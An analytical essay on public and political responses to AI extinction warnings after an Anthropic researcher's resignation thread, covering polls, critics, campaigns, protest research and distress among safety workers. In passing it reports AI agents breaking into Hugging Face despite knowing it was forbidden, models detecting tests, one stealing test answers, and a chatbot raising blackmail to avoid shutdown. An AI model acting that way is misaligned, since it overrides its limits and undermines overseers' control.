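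Economists have a simpler model of how such copying can start, the information cascade. Suppose each person's own judgment of a claim is right 60% of the time, and the first two people to judge it both publicly accept it. A third person who privately doubts the claim now has two judgments in favor and one, their own, against. If all three are equally reliable, one for and one against cancel out, leaving a 60% chance that the claim is true, so the third person accepts it too. Everyone after that is in the same position and learns nothing from the additional acceptances. If the claim is false, the chance that the first two people both wrongly accept it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

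If either version of the cascade account is right, luck matters a great deal, and almost identical warnings should get very different responses. Belief should also rise with repetition, even when nobody has learned anything new, and fade once people stop talking about the subject. Similar warnings before Coxon's failed, which fits the first prediction. Testing the other two would require surveys that ask the same people about extinction before, during and after the episode. The cascade account also poorly describes Hubinger and Marks, who had their own reasons for their views and were not copying a popular post.

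Sceptics pointed to the press coverage. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy had shared it within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. Lambert thinks Coxon probably told safety advocates in advance and asked them to spread the word, which he considers normal. He sees opportunism but no conspiracy, since nobody involved knew how far the post would spread.

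This kind of planning can explain the thread's fast start but not its eventual reach, because companies and campaigners arrange press exclusives every week and almost none of them lead to 100 million views. Most likely, the interview gave the thread an early push, and the summer's events and existing hostility to AI companies made readers receptive. Hubinger's reply then probably turned an unusually successful resignation post into a national story. X could test this by publishing hourly views, which would show whether they jumped after Hubinger posted.

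### Critics of the warning

Lambert accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the labs agrees with him, but objects that they have no proof that self-improving AI will produce the disaster they expect. They extrapolate from the current speed of progress, and its growing dependence on AI tools, to systems that are superhuman at everything. Lambert thinks this leaves out the people who still have to build models and allocate limited computing power. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and programming but remains weak at intuition and creativity. He argues that researchers are not seeing the compounding efficiency gains, and the far smaller and cheaper models, that should already have appeared if each generation could build a much better one.

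He also thinks so many insiders are afraid partly because those who bet on AI early have been right repeatedly, which makes them trust their next forecast, even though past success does not guarantee it. They also work among colleagues with what he calls "a religious energy", especially at Anthropic, which he thinks distorts their judgment. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously.

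One of Lambert's readers replied that the Hugging Face break-in had already involved a loss of control, without any self-improvement. Lambert had called it "a huge win" that the AI agents seemed to be pursuing their assigned task. But according to a METR and Redwood research report that the reader quoted, the agents knew that hacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, and this "very rarely limited their behavior". Nobody had meant them to work together, either. The reader added that even perfect obedience would not be enough, because somebody will eventually give such a system careless or malicious instructions. The reader suspected that the underlying disagreement with Lambert was about whether progress would soon level off.

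That is probably right, and Lambert's case has a weakness here. He expects AI to be superhuman at mathematical research, which is usually thought to demand intuition and creativity, so it is hard to be confident that other kinds of research will stay out of its reach. But he is right that nobody has demonstrated the step from a model that steals test answers to one that can kill everyone. In his seven posts, Coxon relied on what experts believe and did not try to demonstrate that step. Their belief justifies taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how the danger would come about.

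The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport was shocked less by Coxon's warning than by a senior Anthropic employee's confirmation of it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Such warnings have been wrong before, at least about the timing. The word "threatened" in Newport's title is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing a danger he works to prevent, but it captures how the statement sounds to people who never agreed to run a one-in-ten risk and were hearing about it from a company that was creating it.

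Other critics thought the warning was useless even if true. Emily Forlini, an AI reporter writing in Fortune, complained that such posts leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". Research on fear appeals offers some support for this complaint, since frightening messages work better when they include an action that would help. Coxon did include one, but it was for lab researchers, who must have been a tiny share of his audience. Governments could enact a temporary ban, but other readers could at most ask for one. Tens of thousands of people decided for themselves what to do and signed up to PauseAI's campaign.

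Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether he would have done more good by staying and raising his concerns internally. The question applies less to Coxon than to the safety researchers who left before him, because his job was to make models more capable and, as a recent arrival, he was unlikely to change the company's strategy.

### Was it marketing?

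Many people read Hubinger's reply either as a terrible blunder or as "fear marketing" in the weeks before Anthropic's share sale. The second reading has a serious argument behind it. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is enormously powerful, which investors value. It can present itself as the responsible choice among dangerous competitors, and it may hope for strict rules that small rivals could not afford to follow. The company need not be lying, because it can sincerely hold a belief that is also good for business.

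This theory fits Coxon poorly, because he had given up the shares that a successful sale would have made valuable. That objection is weaker for Hubinger, since a serving employee of his seniority presumably has equity. Even so, his statement that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build makes odd advertising, because it would lead an investor to expect accidents, lawsuits or a ban. When CBS asked Anthropic for a comment, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which is how its marketing normally sounds. The theory also doesn't explain why Pachocki and the OpenAI staff spoke up, since they would have been helping a competitor to sell its shares.

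Lambert thinks the episode was "very bad for the AI ecosystem" because it pushed people towards the extremes. Enthusiasts for rapid progress can now dismiss every safety concern as the delusion of "doomers", and people who worry about cyberattacks but not extinction have little room between the two camps.

### Politicians and the weeks after

Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was preparing legislation to pause AI development and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. That week Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees"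 on AI safety, according to Fortune (2026).

Sanders had been working on a bill before Coxon's thread appeared, so Coxon's influence is easy to overstate. A senator who calls something scary may also still not vote to restrict it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. Coxon does seem to have made it easier for mainstream politicians to talk about extinction. Lichtenberg observes that no earlier resignation had produced such a quick response from both parties.

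Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry. In several interviews in the first days after his resignation, he was milder than in his thread. He said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI was safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it became more powerful. He compared its development to *The Terminator*. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly", and that models that detect when somebody is testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

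Coxon discussed his shares and his reasons for leaving, but he did not describe anxiety, sleeplessness or any other symptom. In his thread he invited colleagues to imagine how the next few years would feel, without saying how the last few had felt to him. He did suffer socially. According to Lambert, people from many factions in AI made him a scapegoat and picked over his personal life and the data attached to his X account. Several established researchers who knew him defended his good faith.

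## A bestseller, paid video creators and what alarming messages do to opinion

Coxon wrote seven posts that other people spread, but many public warnings about extinction come from planned campaigns backed by a publisher or a budget. Two of the most ambitious date from 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, and AI safety groups began paying popular video creators to cover the dangers of AI.

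### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They argue largely through parables and tell a story in which an AI called Sable destroys humanity. They end by calling for an international ban so strict that nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without being monitored.

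The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* barely complies with PauseAI's rule against claiming that death is certain, because it is conditional. It also implies that people can avoid that outcome by preventing anyone from building superhuman AI, but some readers will forget the "if". A Substack account in the name of the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had posted about the book, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

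The book entered the *New York Times* list of print and electronic nonfiction at number seven. The publisher doesn't seem to have released total sales. MIRI had asked its supporters months earlier to preorder copies, and preorders count towards first-week sales, so the ranking partly reflects how well organised its existing followers were.

David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* found the book's argument clear but its conclusion hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared reading it to being shut in a room with annoying students who are trying mushrooms for the first time. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker objected that the authors offer parables where they need evidence, and that their talk of godlike machines flatters the companies they want to stop.

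Some of the most useful criticism of the book came from people who take the danger seriously. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that its central claim, that humanity gets only one try, depends on AI becoming vastly more capable in a sudden jump. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. The authors reply that even gradual progress must eventually produce the first system able to overpower people, and nobody can safely practice for that. The philosopher William MacAskill criticized their comparison of AI development with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced a species that invented contraception. He argued that AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect and retrain their systems, and that a system with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily want everyone dead. These objections are good reasons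 to doubt that extinction is certain, but they are consistent with a 10% risk.

### Paying people who already have an audience

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, ending in April 2026. They included former climate activists and someone who had recently switched from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to novels. During the fellowship, 60% of what they made had to be about AI's impact on society. Fellows could meet that quota without mentioning extinction, since videos about automation at work also counted. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about jobs.

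The Philadelphia Inquirer does not name the fellowship's funder, but it gives figures for other groups. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration brought it 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, YouTube star Hank Green's science series, got 1.8 million.

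Viewers may not always know who paid for a video. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions and then labels the video. The US Federal Trade Commission expects people who endorse something for money to say so clearly, but its guidance is written for products and services, which a video arguing that AI is dangerous does not sell. A fellowship is even harder to classify because the organisers required a quota of content on the subject but did not buy any particular video. The reporting describes no rule requiring fellows to tell viewers about the fellowship, though one would be wise for a campaign that accuses companies of hiding what they know.

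David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now runs a political fund, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Wealthy technology donors had indeed spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade elite institutions to take extinction seriously. Green responded to suspicions about his own work by saying that he exposes viewers to a variety of views. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype without being paid, and said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, which someone paid to spread panic would be unlikely to say.

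The timing also weakens Sacks's argument. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, two years before anyone paid *SciShow*, and it was 52% again in June 2026. Opinion did worsen on other measures during the campaign, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). But anger about data centres was growing at the same time, and a few million video views are a weak explanation for a national change in opinion.

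A better criticism is that online audiences reward exaggeration without anyone having to pay for it. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about a chatbot that raised the possibility of blackmail when it faced shutdown in an Anthropic test. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, worries about the money on both sides, which she thinks has polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights.

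### Do warnings distract people from other harms?

Researchers who study bias and misinformation in AI have long shared Hickok's worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of it so far. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five short news items about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

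Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which was too uncertain to rely on after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if no message had any effect.

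The evidence for distraction was weak. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance on the corrected test. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, and the true difference could easily be zero. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

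So reading about extinction probably doesn't make ordinary people care less about deepfakes. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction warnings might draw money or officials' time away from deepfakes, because a research funder with a fixed budget, unlike a survey participant, has to choose between the two.

### Which messages work, and who should give them

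Longer texts can change opinion more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The result for safety testing was about 37 times as probable if readers' views had changed as if they had not (a Bayes factor of 37), and for social impact the ratio was about 147,000. But the study could not determine whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI, the subject closest to extinction. This part of the study also had no control group, so some of the change could come from spending half an hour answering questions about AI.

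The other 718 participants read neutral explanations, some of which described AI in human terms, saying that it "thinks" and "decides". This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. A text's claims seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

The Harvard lecture that barely moved its audience's average estimate of the risk was a talk by Soares about the book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-authored, shows that people new to the topic changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. The experts may have already heard the arguments, or they may have seen the weak points. Everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about the book, and 93% already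 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction came last of six themes. The researchers suspect that the book's title puts people off by reminding them of death, though they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their method ranks messages against each other, so one theme must come last even if all six work, and it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind.

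The ranking may also be out of date. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts to conservative and liberal focus groups, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Catastrophic risk then no longer sounded like fearmongering to either group.

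This is weak evidence, since the firm gives no sample sizes and also changed other parts of the script. The finding is still plausible, because to believe an executive's warning, listeners have to trust somebody who is selling the product, while a break-in has already happened. The finding also supports the view that the summer's events had prepared the public for Coxon.

The tone of a message about AI risk affects which policies people support. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening account of AI catastrophe raised their sense of danger most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, apparently because it persuaded them that regulation could work. The frightening account was better at increasing support for a six-month pause. This roughly fits research on efficacy in fear appeals and suggests that campaigners should choose their tone according to the policy they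 want.

How long any of these effects last is unknown. In the studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues, and in the Harvard survey, participants answered questions in the same session in which they received the message, and none of the three reports a later follow-up. The studies also measured mostly beliefs, and none required participants to march, donate or call a politician. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their outcomes, but their article gives no result for it.

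### What the polls asked

Pollsters don't seem to have asked the same question about extinction both before and after September 2026, and their questions differ too much to show a trend. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a poll on whether AI could threaten civilisation, which could happen without extinction. A YouGov poll from the same year, cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), asked about concern over extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll on whether extinction was *likely*, a much stronger statement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a weaker statement, whether people were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and someone who puts the chance at 2% could sensibly say yes to that.

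Poll questions about slowing down AI vary as much. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, asked about a pause lasting until safety is proven. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that offered a choice between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026 Data for Progress tested the Sanders and Casar proposal, which combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so the result, reported by Common Dreams, doesn't separate support for the pause from support for the ban. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll that included a question on whether AI was developing too fast.

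| Date | Pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Could AI threaten civilisation? | 61% yes |
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned about AI causing humanity's extinction? | 43% at least somewhat |
| 2023 | YouGov | Six-month pause on AI development? | About 60% in favour |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |
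| December 2025 | Fox News | Careful or rapid development? | 8 in 10 careful |
| May to June 2026 | The Argument | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% yes |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI until there are rules, and ban superintelligence? | Over two-thirds in favour |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
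| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | What should US AI companies do? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The difference between the 43% of 2023 and the 73% of September 2026 may partly reflect a real increase in fear of extinction, but it doesn't show that fear soared. A week after Coxon's thread, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a similarly high figure, but 63% is hardly different from the 61% of May 2023. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll with similar findings, though "terrified" is Landymore's word.

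Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after Coxon's post. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At the end of September, three weeks after the post, 53% did. The question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. But Coxon did not turn the public against AI in general, because most people were already against it.

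Support for slowing down is broad and much less sensitive to wording, though polls tend to show the most support when their sponsors favor it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards, which the institute supports, to every alternative it offered. Stopping is less popular than slowing down, a distinction that CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) draws in its headline and that Quinnipiac's figures also show. A large minority therefore supports PauseAI's demand, and that support would be larger if people who want to slow down would accept a pause as a way of doing so. A permanent ban, which Stop AI wants, would presumably have fewer supporters.

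No pollster seems to have asked what the public thinks of PauseAI, Stop AI or the people who fasted. The closest figure comes from a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust those leaders don't necessarily support the activists, and most of the public may never have heard of them.

### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

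Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seem only slightly more likely than other voters to treat it as a political priority. In the poll that Jain describes, of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI. Based on these rounded figures, roughly one in 13 of those who expect extinction named AI, compared with one in 18 of the other voters.

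Many of these voters probably formed their opinion when the pollster called. If they held it as firmly as Wynd Kaufmyn does, they would be unlikely to put the price of groceries first.

Worries about nearer harms are more common. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In June 2026, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Opposition to a local data centre had reached at least 71%, which Lichtenberg notes is higher than opposition to a nuclear plant. Even when Quinnipiac asked about harm to humanity, 52% worried more about people misusing AI and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the danger the activists warn about.

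These fears overlap. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. "Human control" can mean preventing a rogue superintelligence or having a person answer the phone at the bank.

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Opponents cited utility bills, water and pollution, so the results are direct evidence of views on data centres but not on extinction risk.

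Democrats won both houses of Congress, but that result is much harder to interpret because people vote for a candidate for many reasons. The campaign money is a little more informative. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the main industry fund, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and received no new donations in the previous quarter. Its largest effort, $8.2 million against the New York candidate Alex Bores, helped to defeat him, but the winner also came to favour "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Pro-safety funds, including one backed by Anthropic, were growing. After the vote, *Transformer* judged that the industry's groups had done poorly but that AI had decided few races other than local ones.

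The elections can show that opposing AI regulation had become a liability, or at least that $28 million did not make it an asset, but they can't show that voters fear extinction. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask voters in exit polls why they voted as they did, and separate concern about electricity bills from fear of extinction.

### What disruptive protest did for other movements

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how the public reacts to AI protesters, so the evidence comes from protests for other causes. *The Activist's Dilemma*, a 2020 paper by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, describes six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion or to Donald Trump. Readers supported the movement less when protesters blocked a highway or vandalised property than when they protested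 moderately. In five of the six experiments, readers also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their earlier views on it. They considered the behaviour immoral and stopped identifying with the protesters. The dilemma is that these actions also attract attention, which quiet protests rarely do.

An unpopular group may still help others in its movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, though it can also be harmful, since extremists may make moderates look reasonable or make the whole cause look mad. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in 2022 with 2,772 people in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. The radicals' tactics caused this, as a radical agenda pursued by ordinary means made no such difference.

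In 2024, Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues reported a similar result outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and the study had no comparison group because the whole country lived through the same week. Simpson also worked on both studies, so they are less independent than studies by two separate teams.

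If this carries over to AI, Stop AI's blockades reduced support for Stop AI and helped PauseAI. The effect would come from tactics like chaining the door, since Simpson's results suggest that demanding a permanent ban would not by itself make a pause look moderate. PauseAI would also be right to keep its distance from Stop AI, because people can only contrast two groups if they can tell them apart.

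There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over. Simpson's participants had just read about both groups, and drivers on the M25 could not avoid Just Stop Oil. Hardly anybody saw Stop AI lock an empty office on a Saturday, and people who have never heard of either group can't compare them. British people also already knew what climate change was, whereas a blockade of OpenAI may be the first a passer-by hears of extinction from AI. And these studies found increased goodwill towards an organisation, which is much less than getting a law passed.

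Simpson's findings are harder to apply to the attack on Altman's home. Some of the radical groups in the experiments used violence, and the moderates still gained support, but those moderates had no connection with the violent group. The man accused of the attack, by contrast, had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, and within two days a White House adviser blamed "doomers" in general.

Hunger strikes and marches mostly fall outside this research. Feinberg and colleagues counted a protest as extreme if observers saw it as harmful to other people or highly disruptive, and a hunger strike outside an office is neither. The strikers may have avoided the activist's dilemma, though they also got far less attention than protesters who block motorways.

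## Distress among people who expect an AI catastrophe

People who expected AI to kill everyone were arguing about how to live with that belief before anyone marched against AI labs. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave them a specific subject for that argument when he published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people working on the problem should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

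### "Death With Dignity" and its readers

Yudkowsky worried about motivation, because few people can work hard to double a chance of survival that will still be close to zero. He therefore proposed measuring progress in the log odds of survival. The odds are the probability that humanity survives divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a project that doubles them earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. Measured this way, a tiny improvement feels like an achievement, but the better of two plans is still the one that makes survival more likely, because log odds rise whenever the probability does.

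Yudkowsky also applied the idea of dignity to how people should behave. He told readers not to pretend that a hopeless scheme would work, not to lie to keep others calm, and not to break ethical rules in desperation. He said anyone who needed to break down should do it in private or with a trusted friend. He wrote that he had partly burned himself out when the odds looked better, and was now trying a little less hard. At the end, he imagined a reader who hoped it was all an April Fool's joke. He replied, "Why, of course!", then left readers to decide for themselves whether it was. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, thought most of it was serious, because he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

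The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked for mental health guidance. Another objected that aiming to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, and a third expected the post to harm some people psychologically. But it persuaded at least one reader to start working on alignment, because the experts evidently had no plan. Another compared giving up the need to believe in success to noticing one's feet on the ground, and called the ground "a more fun and joyful place to live".

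In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) wrote that he found the phrase "die with dignity" "demotivating and depressing" because it made him think of terminally ill patients. He suggested copying losing players of the card game Magic: The Gathering, who plan around the few cards that could still win them the game. He thought this was the same strategy with a better mindset. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Commenters replied that card players know which cards are left, but nobody knows what might still save humanity, so people could talk themselves into a reckless gamble.

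Readers' earlier hopes may explain much of the disagreement. Giving up on a rescue could be a relief to someone who had been straining to believe in one, but a loss to someone who had taken it for granted. The comments can't show which reaction was more common, because most readers don't comment.

### Study, savings and children

Some students have left or paused their studies because they fear an AI catastrophe. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that she "might not be alive to graduate". She went to work as a technical writer for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Adam Kaufman took leave from Harvard to join Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive.

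*The Atlantic* reported the same month that Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, did not pay into a retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people were still alive.

None of this proves that the four were distressed. Blair and Kaufman left for jobs they considered urgent, and a calm person who shared Soares's forecast might well stop saving. If the belief turns out to be wrong, these decisions would still have done harm, mostly to young people without a degree or a pension.

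Luisa Rodriguez hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to choose careers tackling the world's largest problems. In an interview recorded in June 2026, she described "relentless guilt" about resting and said that fear of disappointing others drives much of her work. She also admitted to "a bit of a saviour complex", since feeling guilty about a few hours off makes sense only if those hours might be decisive. She said some of her colleagues have to decide whether to delay or forgo having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers.

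The entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg said he had always been a worrier and once had trouble enjoying a weekend, so by his own account his worrying didn't start with AI.

Some people become frightened quickly. In February 2023 the podcaster Ryan Sean Adams, who mostly covered cryptocurrency, interviewed Yudkowsky and warned listeners not to play the episode unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He told them, "I'm leaving this episode shaken."

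Relationships can suffer because friends and relatives don't share the belief, or don't act on it. One volunteer in Philadelphia wrote that thinking about AI safety at all was "a bit crazymaking" outside the San Francisco Bay Area, because so few people understood. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes a woman whose therapist treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious, and a researcher with nobody nearby to talk to. These two examples are sketches of typical problems rather than case histories.

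### What surveys have found

Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Rodriguez (2026) gives the sample as about 80, though between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. From a list of psychological difficulties, they chose these:

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
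|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties. Just over half said these at least moderately reduced their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, though most were still working. According to Greenberg, very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

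Neither Greenberg nor Rodriguez gives a response rate, so the percentages can't be applied to the whole field. If anxious people were three times as likely as others to fill in a questionnaire about psychological difficulties, the 54% who reported anxiety would correspond to about 28% of everyone invited. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they were exhausted, the share would be about 70%, and nothing published about the survey rules out either figure.

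Earlier surveys covered effective altruists in general, many of whom work on poverty or animal welfare. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* reports that in two weeks, 303 respondents in 2018 had worked 16,737 hours and lost another 1,758 to mental illness, or nearly six hours each. People who were more involved in the movement had slightly better mental health, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people whom the movement made miserable may have left before the survey. The analysts found more mental illness than they would have expected by chance, but couldn't tell whether the movement attracted people with mental disorders or the survey did.

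*2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems in the 352 responses it analysed, but the survey was not designed to measure how common they were in the effective altruism movement. A reader of *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* asked whether people adjust their answers when an effective altruist organisation runs the survey. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* is anonymous and invites people who are thriving as well as those who are struggling. This should help, though people still choose whether to take part.

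None of these surveys covers activists as a group. Nobody seems to have surveyed the mental health of PauseAI's or Stop AI's members, so the evidence about it comes from interviews.

### The belief and other causes

Someone who works 70 hours a week on AI safety because they think the world may end could be distressed by that belief, the hours, or both. The most common problem among Greenberg's respondents was trouble switching off, which is common in many jobs. One wrote that because the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". For that respondent, the belief contributes to distress partly by making overwork feel obligatory.

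Work-related distress is also common in other professions. In a 2020 *Nature* survey, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work, and hardly any of them can have been worried about extinction. Among Greenberg's respondents, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, although the two surveys asked different questions. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* also points out that burnout is widespread in teaching and health care, and that construction and mining have the highest risk of suicide.

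Many newcomers to AI safety lack secure jobs and move between fellowships lasting a few months. MATS, which trains alignment researchers, followed up 18 people five months after they had finished an extended fellowship. Three were unemployed and six were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants. This insecurity weakens the argument, made by some people in the field, that AI safety is too well funded to be compared with academia and that similar distress would therefore suggest the subject itself does extra harm. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, whose author spent a summer at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations, reports "a fair amount of burnout" there and asks whether the field thinks enough about people once it has recruited them.

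Conflict within groups may also cause distress. In Greenberg's survey, 28% of respondents reported interpersonal difficulties. Sam Kirchner disappeared days after a quarrel with the rest of Stop AI.

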